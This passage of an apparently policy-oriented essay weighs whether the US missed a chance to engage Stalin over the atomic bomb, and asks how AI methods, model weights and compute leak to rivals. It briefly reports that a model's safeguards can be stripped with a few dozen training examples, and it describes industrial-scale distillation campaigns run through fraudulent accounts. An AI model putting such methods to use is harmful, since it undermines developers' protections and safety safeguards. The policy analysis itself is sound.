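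Holloway finds that Stalin expected the next world war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. He was not preparing for an early war with the United States. His immediate fear was that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that after Truman's remark Stalin talked of speeding up the Soviet project for this reason. Radchenko thinks Stalin also wanted the bomb as a mark of great-power status. He was less impressed by it as a weapon, and told the Polish Communist leader Władysław Gomułka in November 1945 that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars.

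Stalin's fear of American pressure also made him less willing to compromise on other matters, since he thought any concession would invite more demands. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Byrnes told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if the stalling went on he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Stalin instructed Molotov to show "complete adamancy". That month Stimson had warned Truman against negotiating with the bomb on his hip, and the Soviet evidence supports him, since atomic pressure made Moscow more stubborn.

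Stalin's motives give less reason to think he would have accepted the terms Stimson proposed. A halt in bomb production would have eased his fear of American pressure only if he trusted Washington to keep its word, and it would not have raised the Soviet Union's status.

### What historians conclude about an offer

Holloway says he sympathised with Bohr's view when he began his book but no longer held it when he finished. He doubts that Stalin would have accepted international control, however much the Allies had told him beforehand. "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb," Holloway writes in a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes. He reasons that Stalin and Molotov would have counted the American bomb as part of the balance of power even if Truman had never tried to exploit it. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious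 remedy.

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they think the bomb was the main obstacle, because neither state could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. Taken literally, this standard would also have ruled out the arms treaties that the two countries signed later. But by then each could retaliate after an attack, so cheating offered much less gain than in 1945.

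Craig and Radchenko also argue that once the public learned of Soviet spying, any scheme that gave up the atomic monopoly and relied on Soviet good faith would have been "political suicide" for Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much the espionage affected American policy. But if Craig and Radchenko are right, an approach in 1944 or the summer of 1945 would have faced less opposition in Washington than one in 1946, whatever Stalin thought of it.

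Vladislav Zubok, another historian of Soviet foreign policy, agrees that Stalin was determined to build the bomb after August 1945. But Zaidi and Dafoe cite Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died that autumn, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Other rivals would probably refuse a similar offer if the obstacle was the bomb itself, but if it was Stalin, the Soviet refusal is much weaker evidence of what another government would do.

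Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the 1946 talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Holloway quotes him in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko's next sentence, which writers cite less often, was "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Gromyko was describing a choice Stalin made while he expected the Americans to keep their bombs. Nobody tested what Stalin would have done if he had expected them to give theirs up, although it is hard to see how Truman could have convinced him that they would.

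The closest thing to a record of Stalin bargaining over the bomb is a set of cables he exchanged with Molotov in late 1946. The Americans were criticizing the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, so Molotov suggested adding special inspection bodies under the UN Security Council. Stalin approved two days later. He was evidently willing to change his public position on inspection, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and he had already started his crash programme. Holloway warns that the cables do not show that either man thought an agreement was possible or desirable. They are equally consistent with an effort to look reasonable while work on the bomb continued.

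All these judgements rest on thin evidence about Stalin's intentions. In 1994 Holloway said that the Soviet sources were far more fragmentary than the American and British ones, and that the most important archive on Stalin's foreign policy was still closed to foreign researchers. Russia has since released a great deal of material about the bomb programme, but he said in 2018 that it would not change his basic story. There are much better records of what Stalin ordered than of what he might have accepted. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who helped start the British project, noted in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book that the sources on foreign policy sometimes allow only speculation about Stalin's intentions.

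The evidence is uncertain even for famous scenes. Truman remembered Stalin saying at Potsdam that he hoped the Americans would use the new weapon on Japan. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, heard Stalin say only thank you, and Stalin's interpreter said he merely nodded. Two English translations of Kurchatov's notes from a January 1946 meeting also contradict each other. Stalin says it is not necessary to do the work quickly and in crude forms in the Wilson Center's 1994 translation, but tells Kurchatov to work that way in Radchenko's. Interpretations of Stalin's intentions can therefore depend on a few handwritten lines, although in this case the decree of August 1945 leaves little doubt that he wanted speed.

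### Whether 1944 was different

Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before Hiroshima, but most of the evidence for Stalin's resolve comes from after it. In 1944 the Soviet programme was tiny, its director was complaining of neglect, and Beria doubted his own agents. Stalin had not yet seen what a bomb could do to a city or heard Byrnes joke about using one. Radchenko argues that the implicit threat of Hiroshima "made the Cold War practically inevitable". If so, Stalin's attitude in late 1945 was partly a result of not trying Bohr's proposal, which is a problem for historians who use that attitude to judge the proposal.

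Stalin could also pursue the bomb and make concessions at the same time. On 16 August 1945 he asked Truman to let Soviet forces occupy part of Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. Truman refused on 18 August. Stalin ordered the crash bomb programme on 20 August, and on 22 August he called off the Hokkaido landing his navy had planned for 24 August. Radchenko reads the retreat as a late attempt to save the relationship with Washington, and thinks fear of the bomb had little to do with it.

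But the small size of the Soviet programme does not prove that Soviet leaders had little interest in a bomb. The country was fighting for its survival until well into 1943, and they doubted that a bomb would work in time to matter. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. A government could spend a fortune and still have no weapon, so it had good reason to hold back until it knew that success was possible. Hiroshima removed that doubt, but an official American statement in 1944 that a bomb was on its way might have removed much of it a year earlier and prompted the larger Soviet effort that Bohr hoped to prevent.

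Soviet suspicion and a severe shortage of uranium would have limited the damage. Beria suspected a trap when his own spies reported the project, and he might well have suspected one if Roosevelt had announced it. In August 1945 the Soviets still did not know where they would get enough uranium, and they found the largest deposits only in 1946, in their zone of Germany. A crash programme in the autumn of 1944 would have run short of ore almost at once. Bohr's approach might therefore have brought the Soviet bomb forward by some months, a risk that Stimson later accepted openly in his own proposal.

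The evidence from 1944 suggests that Stalin was in less of a hurry to get a bomb than he was a year later, but no more willing to do without one. Whether not approaching him then was a missed chance depends on what an approach needed to achieve.

### Stopping the bomb and limiting the arms race

Holloway's conclusion is about whether Stalin would have given up a Soviet bomb. The two governments might still have agreed on how many bombs each would build, or at least reduced the fear that drove them to build more. By Carnegie Quarterly's figures, the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 56 in 1948, so there was time to discuss limits while the numbers were low. Stalin did not expect an early war, which should have made him less eager to build a large arsenal quickly.

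The two governments barely tried to bargain over the bomb. Holloway found that between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN talks in June 1946, they never discussed what it meant for them. Their only exchange about it was in December 1945, when Byrnes went to Moscow to propose the UN commission. This lack of discussion caused problems later. The Soviets kept their first bomb test in 1949 secret and made misleading claims after Truman announced it. According to Holloway, the test alarmed Washington even though the Soviet Union had no significant atomic force at the time. The two governments might have reacted more calmly if they had been used to discussing the bomb.

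There is less evidence that Stalin would have accepted a limit on numbers. He invested in long-range rockets and jet aircraft from the end of the war, and Soviet scientists began work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, before they had tested an atomic one. A draft directive for Soviet negotiators from November 1948 described quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. Only the United States had bombs to give up under such a ban. The directive was written during the Berlin blockade, when relations were about as bad as they had ever been, so it is poor evidence of what Stalin would have said three years earlier. But nothing in the cables or memoirs shows that he was ever interested in such a limit.

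Some cooperation followed Stalin's death in March 1953. In 1955 the Soviet Union took part in an international conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from the two sides met again after nearly two decades, and Kurchatov went to England to lecture on fusion power. In 1945 Stimson had suggested sharing the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Moscow joined in only ten years later, when it had a new leader and its own bomb, and the record does not show which of these changes mattered more.

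## What evidence would show that an opportunity was missed?

Historians of the early Cold War often write about what might have happened "if only" someone had acted differently. Columbia Magazine's review of Robert Dallek's *The Lost Peace* repeats two examples: if only Truman had pressed for a new summit with Stalin after Hiroshima and invited him to help ban atomic weapons, and if only Stalin had admitted how much he feared a German revival and promised self-determination in Eastern Europe. The historian Frank Costigliola argues that the Cold War could have been avoided had Roosevelt lived. The New Republic praised his research but found the argument far-fetched.

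To claim that leaders missed an opportunity is to claim that a better outcome was within reach and that they lost it by not taking a particular available step. This depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Historians can learn from documents which options Truman had, but they cannot observe what would have followed from the ones he did not take.

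The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* that Washington and Moscow missed numerous chances to settle their differences and control the arms race because neither trusted the other. She compares what each side wanted and finds that their goals were often complementary, so an agreement should have been attainable. Her work is the best support for the premise that trust can decide whether rivals reach a deal. But all five of her cases date from 1953 or later, when Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Her method also requires good evidence of what Moscow wanted, which is scarce for 1944 and 1945.

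### Four tests

Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a collection first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Virmajoki (2020) reviews them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. A good counterfactual specifies what changes and what follows, makes assumptions that fit together, and alters as few well-established facts as possible. Its principles agree with established theory and with the statistics, and have consequences that researchers can test elsewhere. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, adds that predictions should be short-term and should allow for later events that return history to its old course.

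For a missed-opportunity claim, these criteria come down to four questions:

1. Was a specific alternative on the table?
2. Could the decision-maker have chosen it?
3. Is there evidence from the other side that it would have responded?
4. Would the difference have lasted?

Nobody can check the claim that Roosevelt should have engaged Stalin without knowing when he should have done so, what he should have offered, and what would have gone better. But as Levy points out, every added detail makes the imagined course of events less likely.

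Whether a leader could have chosen differently depends partly on why he didn't. Levy considers a different choice a small change to history if the option was overlooked because a message was lost or an erratic leader ignored it for no clear reason. The change is much larger if leaders rejected the option because they thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. Virmajoki objects that a far-fetched change can still help explain an event. That is reasonable when a historian wants to know what caused something, but anyone who claims that an opportunity was missed is claiming that the step was available, so they cannot rely on a far-fetched change.

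The assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to estimate how the American economy would have grown without railways. He assumed that cars would have arrived sooner to replace them. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology for cars could have built railways too. Similarly, anyone who imagines Truman halting bomb production in 1945 must also imagine a Congress and an army that would have let him, even as American troops were going home and Soviet troops were staying in Eastern Europe.

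The hardest part is usually showing how the other side would have responded. Political scientists have few reliable laws about how states behave, so Levy accepts weaker generalisations and documents showing what leaders intended to do. He rejects theories made up for a single case. If early disclosure builds trust between rivals, historians should be able to find cases where it did.

Finally, a long chain of events is less likely than any of its links. If a better outcome required four things to go right, and each had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole chain had only a 24% chance. Even an early success might not have lasted. Some historians see the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such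 attack would soon have come along.

People who apply these tests have their own biases. Levy cites evidence that once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how likely it had been, which makes real chances look hopeless in retrospect. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred view of the past. They were more willing to accept such claims when these excused their own failed forecasts. An advocate of AI talks and an opponent may therefore judge the same evidence from 1944 very differently without noticing their bias.

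### Stalin's offer of 1952 and the months after his death

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet Union proposed a peace treaty with Germany, in a note reproduced in GHDI's *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty*. It offered the country the prospect of unity and membership of the United Nations, provided that Germany stayed out of military alliances and all foreign troops left. The Western powers turned the offer down. They saw the note as a ruse to undermine their plans for a West European defence pact, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought Stalin wanted to blame the West for Germany's division.

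Moscow had offered a specific alternative by sending a draft treaty. Western governments could have agreed to discuss it, although both German states were by then closely tied to opposing blocs. American officials advised against discussing its terms and wanted a quick reply so that the allies would not look indecisive to the Germans. John McCloy, the US High Commissioner, reported in a telegram reproduced by GHDI that Germans tended to treat Moscow's note as "a serious offer of unity".

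Historians argued for decades about whether Stalin's 1952 offer of a reunified, neutral Germany was sincere. If it was, Washington, London and Paris were partly to blame for keeping Germany divided, as Ruggenthaler explains in *New Evidence on the Decision-Making Process of the Stalin Note of 1952*, a study based on extensive work in Soviet archives. The Polish-language article *Wielki blef Stalina* (2009), which draws on the files of the Soviet leadership, concludes that the offer was a manoeuvre against West German rearmament and that Moscow was not ready to accept neutrality even for Austria. It declares the dispute settled. According to the Deutschlandmuseum, most historians now share Adenauer's view that the offer was not sincere, but a handful still disagree.

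On the public record, Stalin's 1952 note looked like a better opportunity than anything in 1944 or 1945, because it was an offer from Stalin himself with specific terms. The claim that the West missed a chance lost most of its support when historians read the Soviet files. But those files are better evidence of what Stalin intended than of what he would have done if the West had accepted. He would have had to honour his offer or withdraw it in front of the Germans he was trying to win over. Soviet policy also changed soon after he died, and in 1955 his successors withdrew their troops from Austria in return for its neutrality.

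Historians also disagree about the months after Stalin's death in March 1953. *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, edited by Osgood and Larres, collects essays on whether East and West could then have reached a settlement that greatly eased the Cold War. Soviet foreign policy changed quickly that spring. In May, Churchill, who had rebuffed Bohr in 1944 and was prime minister again, called for a summit. Klaus Larres's own study of Churchill's diplomacy, reviewed by Stanke (2006), examines the opportunity from the American, German and Soviet sides and concludes that it was always slim at best. Larson rates the chance higher, and counts the two years after Stalin's death among her possible turning points.

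The evidence of an opportunity is stronger for 1953 than for 1944 or 1945, because the new Soviet leaders were changing course. If a specialist still finds only a slim chance for 1953, historians should be cautious about claiming a better one under Stalin.

### Could Roosevelt and Truman have chosen differently?

Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, counts possibly four occasions in 1944 when Roosevelt appeared to agree with Bohr, one with Bohr himself and three with Felix Frankfurter. According to Frankfurter, Roosevelt said that the problem of the bomb "worried him to death" and allowed Frankfurter to tell Bohr that the President was eager to explore safeguards. On 7 September Bohr wrote to Roosevelt again, urging him to approach the Soviets while the moment was "most favorable".

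Bernstein finds no sign that Roosevelt acted on Bohr's idea or showed interest in it in discussions with his associates. In June 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill to seek control of the uranium and thorium ores thought necessary for a bomb. In September he signed the Hyde Park paper, and he asked for an investigation into how Frankfurter had learned of the project. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt was practising his usual "genial deception" on Bohr and Frankfurter, and wanted to keep the option of using the bomb to win concessions from Moscow.

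In a 1973 article that Bernstein quotes, the historian Martin Sherwin emphasised what Roosevelt failed to do. Sherwin wrote that if Roosevelt was really so worried, he took no action to remove the danger and made no effort to explore whether Moscow might cooperate. Bernstein, who describes a consistent policy of excluding the Soviets, quotes Sherwin in support of his own argument and calls Sherwin's interpretation "similar to mine". Neither historian describes a president who came close to approaching Stalin, although Sherwin's criticism, read alone, could suggest that Roosevelt neglected a real possibility.

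By Levy's standard, Bohr's approach would have required a large change to history. Roosevelt heard the idea, seemed to like it and did the opposite, so anyone defending the approach has to imagine him wanting something different. The same is probably true of Churchill, because the Quebec Agreement required his consent. Roosevelt's choice also weakens Costigliola's argument that the Cold War would have been avoided if Roosevelt had lived longer. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Roosevelt would probably have acted differently from Truman, but they cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's view that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

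It would have been much easier for Truman to say more at Potsdam. His advisers had already agreed that he should tell Stalin about the bomb, and the two men were standing together. Zaidi and Dafoe say Truman dodged the issue, and find no clear reason why he made so little use of his chances to shape atomic diplomacy. Bernstein argues that Truman inherited Roosevelt's assumptions and that political, psychological and institutional pressures kept him from rethinking them. Those pressures help explain why he did not adopt a new policy, but they hardly prevented him from saying two more sentences to Stalin.

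In September 1945 Truman had Stimson's terms in writing. His cabinet was largely sympathetic but confused about what Stimson was proposing, and Zaidi and Dafoe partly blame Stimson for the confusion.

The table below applies the four tests to all three cases. The answers about Moscow draw on the Soviet evidence, which is thinnest for 1944.

| | Bohr's approach, 1944 | Fuller disclosure at Potsdam, July 1945 | Stimson's plan, September 1945 |
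|---|---|---|---|
| Was a specific alternative on the table? | Partly: the opening conversation was clear, but the later controls were not | Yes: advisers had agreed on the main points | Mostly: the terms were in writing, but without inspection or a date |
| Could the decision-maker have chosen it? | Unlikely: Roosevelt preferred secrecy and needed Churchill's consent | Yes, easily | Possibly, but Byrnes was opposed and Truman did not pursue it |
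| Is there evidence that Moscow would have responded? | Very little either way | Some that Stalin might have been less suspicious, none that he would have given up a bomb | Little, and his crash programme had begun |
| Would the difference have lasted? | Unknown | Doubtful, if Washington went on using the bomb as leverage | Doubtful, without a way to check compliance |

None of the three passes every test. Fuller disclosure at Potsdam was the easiest step to take, but it would probably have changed the least. Stimson's halt could have changed far more, but it needed Truman, Congress and Stalin all to act against what they saw as their interests. Levy quotes the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint that a major counterfactual "will change too much, and a minor one too little" to be useful, but replies that small events can have huge effects, as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand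 did in 1914. A franker conversation at Potsdam could conceivably have had such an effect, but Byrnes's threats in London two months later show how soon something else could have revived Stalin's suspicions.

### Does the failure of 1946 tell us about 1944?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of international control had more than enough causes, including basic strategic obstacles, weak support in both countries and muddled policymaking. They judge that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved international control in 1945 or 1946. Success would have needed radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or an American attack that stalled the Soviet atomic programme.

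Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict is about a binding system of control in 1945 and 1946. Some of the obstacles to such a system already existed in 1944. Any system strict enough to reassure Washington would have required foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Stalin was as secretive in 1944 as he was later. Other obstacles arose or worsened after that. Stalin's crash programme and American reliance on the bomb to defend Europe both followed Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe date the growth of mistrust from early 1945. In 1946 negotiators also had to design a transition to international control while one country had atomic bombs and the other did not, a problem that did not yet exist in 1944.

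An approach in 1944 would also have faced problems that no longer existed by 1946. Nobody knew whether the bomb would work, the war with Germany was not over, and Churchill was firmly opposed. The verdict on 1946 probably also applies to a full system of control proposed in 1944, but it does not apply to the short first conversation that Bohr wanted, which required no inspectors and no transition. That conversation has to be judged separately, and there is very little evidence to judge it on.

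Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the whole period is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock to decision-making could have produced a different outcome. The failure can still be called overdetermined, since the shock would have to be large. One of their examples is if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Because they have only one case, they advise against using its outcome as the main evidence, and instead study how leaders formed beliefs and responded to information.

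A single failure should only slightly lower an estimate of how often such offers succeed. Suppose someone thinks that offers like the one in 1946 succeed either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Their average estimate is 30%, and one failure lowers it to about 24%. The 1946 failure is even weaker evidence about early engagement, because that offer came after the bomb had been used and nobody made an earlier one.

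### Talks can be worth trying at modest odds

Anyone who claims that an opportunity was missed has to show that a better outcome was achievable. Someone arguing for talks only has to show that the potential benefits justify the drawbacks and risks, which can be true even when success is unlikely. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a lottery that offers a 60% chance of $10 with one that offers a 20% chance of $100. The second fails twice as often, but its average payout is $20 rather than $6, so most people should prefer it.

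Diplomacy can work the same way. Suppose success would be worth 100 and any approach means a loss of 2 in effort and secrecy. With a 10% chance of success, the average gain is 8. If the approach also has a 10% chance of speeding up the rival's programme, which would be a loss of 50, the average gain falls to 3. With only a 1% chance of success, the average result is a loss of 1 even without that danger. Historical evidence can help distinguish a 10% chance from a 1% chance, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that there is no agreed way to put numbers on most of what is at stake in foreign policy.

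They also warn against judging a decision by its result. The American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 succeeded, but that does not prove it was a reasonable risk. Likewise, the arms race that followed 1945 does not prove that Truman was wrong to say so little to Stalin. They suggest comparing people's predictions with those that others made from similar information. Supporters of an approach predicted the length of the American lead well. The Soviet bomb came at the early end of the range that Patterson's experts had given. Zaidi and Dafoe record that General Groves was still insisting in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skill to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. But Bohr and Stimson's prediction that Stalin would respond better to an early approach than to a late one cannot be tested, because nobody made an early approach.

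If a missed-opportunity claim fails, an advocate can no longer cite the case as evidence that early talks work. Any further lesson depends on why the claim failed. Roosevelt's preference for secrecy is almost no help in predicting how Beijing would answer an American offer today. Stalin's determination to have his own bomb is more relevant, because other governments may feel the same way about a technology they consider decisive.

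## If AI methods and models leak, what can the leader still offer?

Stimson told Truman's cabinet in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb would get out whether or not the United States shared it. If American knowledge about AI also gets out, Washington will struggle to trade it for Chinese restraint, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions for what Chinese companies can already get. How much this matters depends on what leaks. A leading AI developer's assets include published ideas, unpublished methods, code, trained models, experienced staff and many chips, which reach rivals by different routes and at very different speeds.

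### Ideas, methods and people

Published research is available to everyone at once, though rivals may not notice it. In 1940, American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet scientists saw why it mattered only three years later, when their spies drew attention to plutonium. AI researchers follow each other's papers much more closely, and Washington cannot use research that is already online as a bargaining chip with Beijing.

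AI companies also have unpublished methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect them. A company can keep a trained model in one guarded place, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which RAND says makes them far harder to contain. Some of the protections might need government support and years of preparation.

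A product can also reveal part of a method. An AI company that releases a model with a new ability shows its rivals that the ability is within reach, just as Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb was feasible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its own method. Outsiders cannot tell how much DeepSeek discovered independently and how much it learned from OpenAI's model. Either way, secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for only a few months.

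Staff know things that are never written down, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Each employee who moves takes know-how to another company, from which it can also leak. This route is probably slower than publication because it depends on individuals, but nobody has a good measure of it.

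Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, the pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Ding founded a company in China in 2023. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate Google's computing platform there, according to Business Today (2026).

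A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and later sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Washington still imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

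The ruling makes the case poor evidence of spying by the Chinese state. The case better shows how weak a company's defences can be, since a disorganised thief kept copying files for about eleven months. A competent intelligence service would presumably do better. But plans for a Google data centre are most useful to someone with comparable chips, and prosecutors described an intention to copy the platform, not a working copy.

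### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American developers object to Chinese companies doing it to American models without permission.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of the same practice. Anthropic said the three companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

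The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's daily average over those 14 days was nearly six times the total of about 150,000 that Anthropic had counted for it in February.

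Some of this growth may reflect better detection. In a June letter to senators, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. It later reported more than five times as many for May to July.

Distillation can start almost as soon as a model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

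In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and says the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens the time the companies need to develop a model.

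China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

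The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong. Anthropic matched technical records to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. There is much less evidence about how much the copying helped. The agencies infer from the scale of distillation that it is the core of Chinese development, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from them. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the Chinese developers could do that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify what distillation contributes to China's wider AI sector.

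The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates, because it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of that year. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips.

An American company can slow distillation by withholding its best models from the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But withholding a model loses the company sales, so this protection is probably temporary.

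Distillation may have exposed Chinese secrets too. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The requests included internal code from a large state-owned company and surveillance data from a user who probably had ties to the Chinese military. If that is true, Beijing has its own reason to want rules on distillation.

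### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Some developers give their weights away. DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025, and the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models that year, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026). Beijing would gain nothing if the United States offered it a model no better than the best of these.

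Some American work may already be in such releases. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models, and that Moonshot did the same with its open-weight Kimi K2. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Users can also remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to British government research that Gomes cites.

Developers that keep their weights private have to protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack an AI company and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company. At the highest, Security Level 5, a company could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states.

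More recent work tries to specify how a company could reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) provides a first set of detailed requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a data centre where a company could run its models at that level. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not get companies there, even though they have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

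No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a successful thief would keep quiet. The United States identified Klaus Fuchs as a spy only after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

### Is compute the new plutonium?

Fuchs had given Moscow a detailed bomb design by October 1945, but the first Soviet test came almost four years later. Britain, whose own scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. Ord's cost figures help explain these delays. The sites that produced uranium-235 and plutonium took about 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4%. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that takes money and labour. The Soviets got much of the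 insight from spies but had to do the grind themselves.

Compute seems to play the same part in AI. Advanced chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. GPUs are the main type of AI chip, and Gomes cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A rival that knew every American method but had a fifth of America's computing power could not run as many experiments, train models as large or use as many copies of them.

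But the comparison with plutonium fails in three ways. The most important is that people can copy a model's weights. Training a model takes an enormous amount of work, and the result is a file. A spy who stole it would save a rival the whole training run, as if Fuchs had carried off a plant's entire output of plutonium in a briefcase. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to run it on a large scale. Distillation also saves some of the work of training, although Anthropic argues that doing it at scale requires advanced chips too. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which supports export controls, but training on more than 100 million exchanges certainly takes a lot of computing.

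Chips are also easier to get than plutonium because they are commercial goods. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, while the largest American data centres held more than 100,000. One network that size makes little difference, but nobody knows how many others there are. A company can also rent chips in another country.

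A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper in about two years. But Gomes says the computing power for training the most advanced models continues to concentrate in a few places. More compute can therefore keep a leader's newest models ahead, but it cannot keep any particular ability scarce for long.

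Many people claim that AI spreads faster than the ability to make nuclear weapons. The table below tests this by comparing the delay for each thing a leading developer holds with the roughly four years the Soviets needed to build a bomb after Hiroshima. The delays are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| What the leader has | Main routes to a rival | Likely delay | Faster than the Soviet bomb? |
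|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Papers | Days | Yes, but atomic physics spread this way too |
| Unpublished methods | Staff, spying, clues from products | Months to about two years | Yes, but bomb designs leaked as quickly |
| Code | Theft, staff | Hours to copy, longer to adapt | Yes, if the rival has suitable hardware |
| Staff know-how | People changing jobs | Not measured | Unclear |
| Abilities of released models | Distillation | A day to start, probably months to train a model | Yes |
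| Open weights | Download | Hours | Yes |
| Guarded weights | Theft | Unknown | No known case |
| Compute | Purchase, smuggling, rental, domestic production | Probably years for a comparable amount | Probably not |

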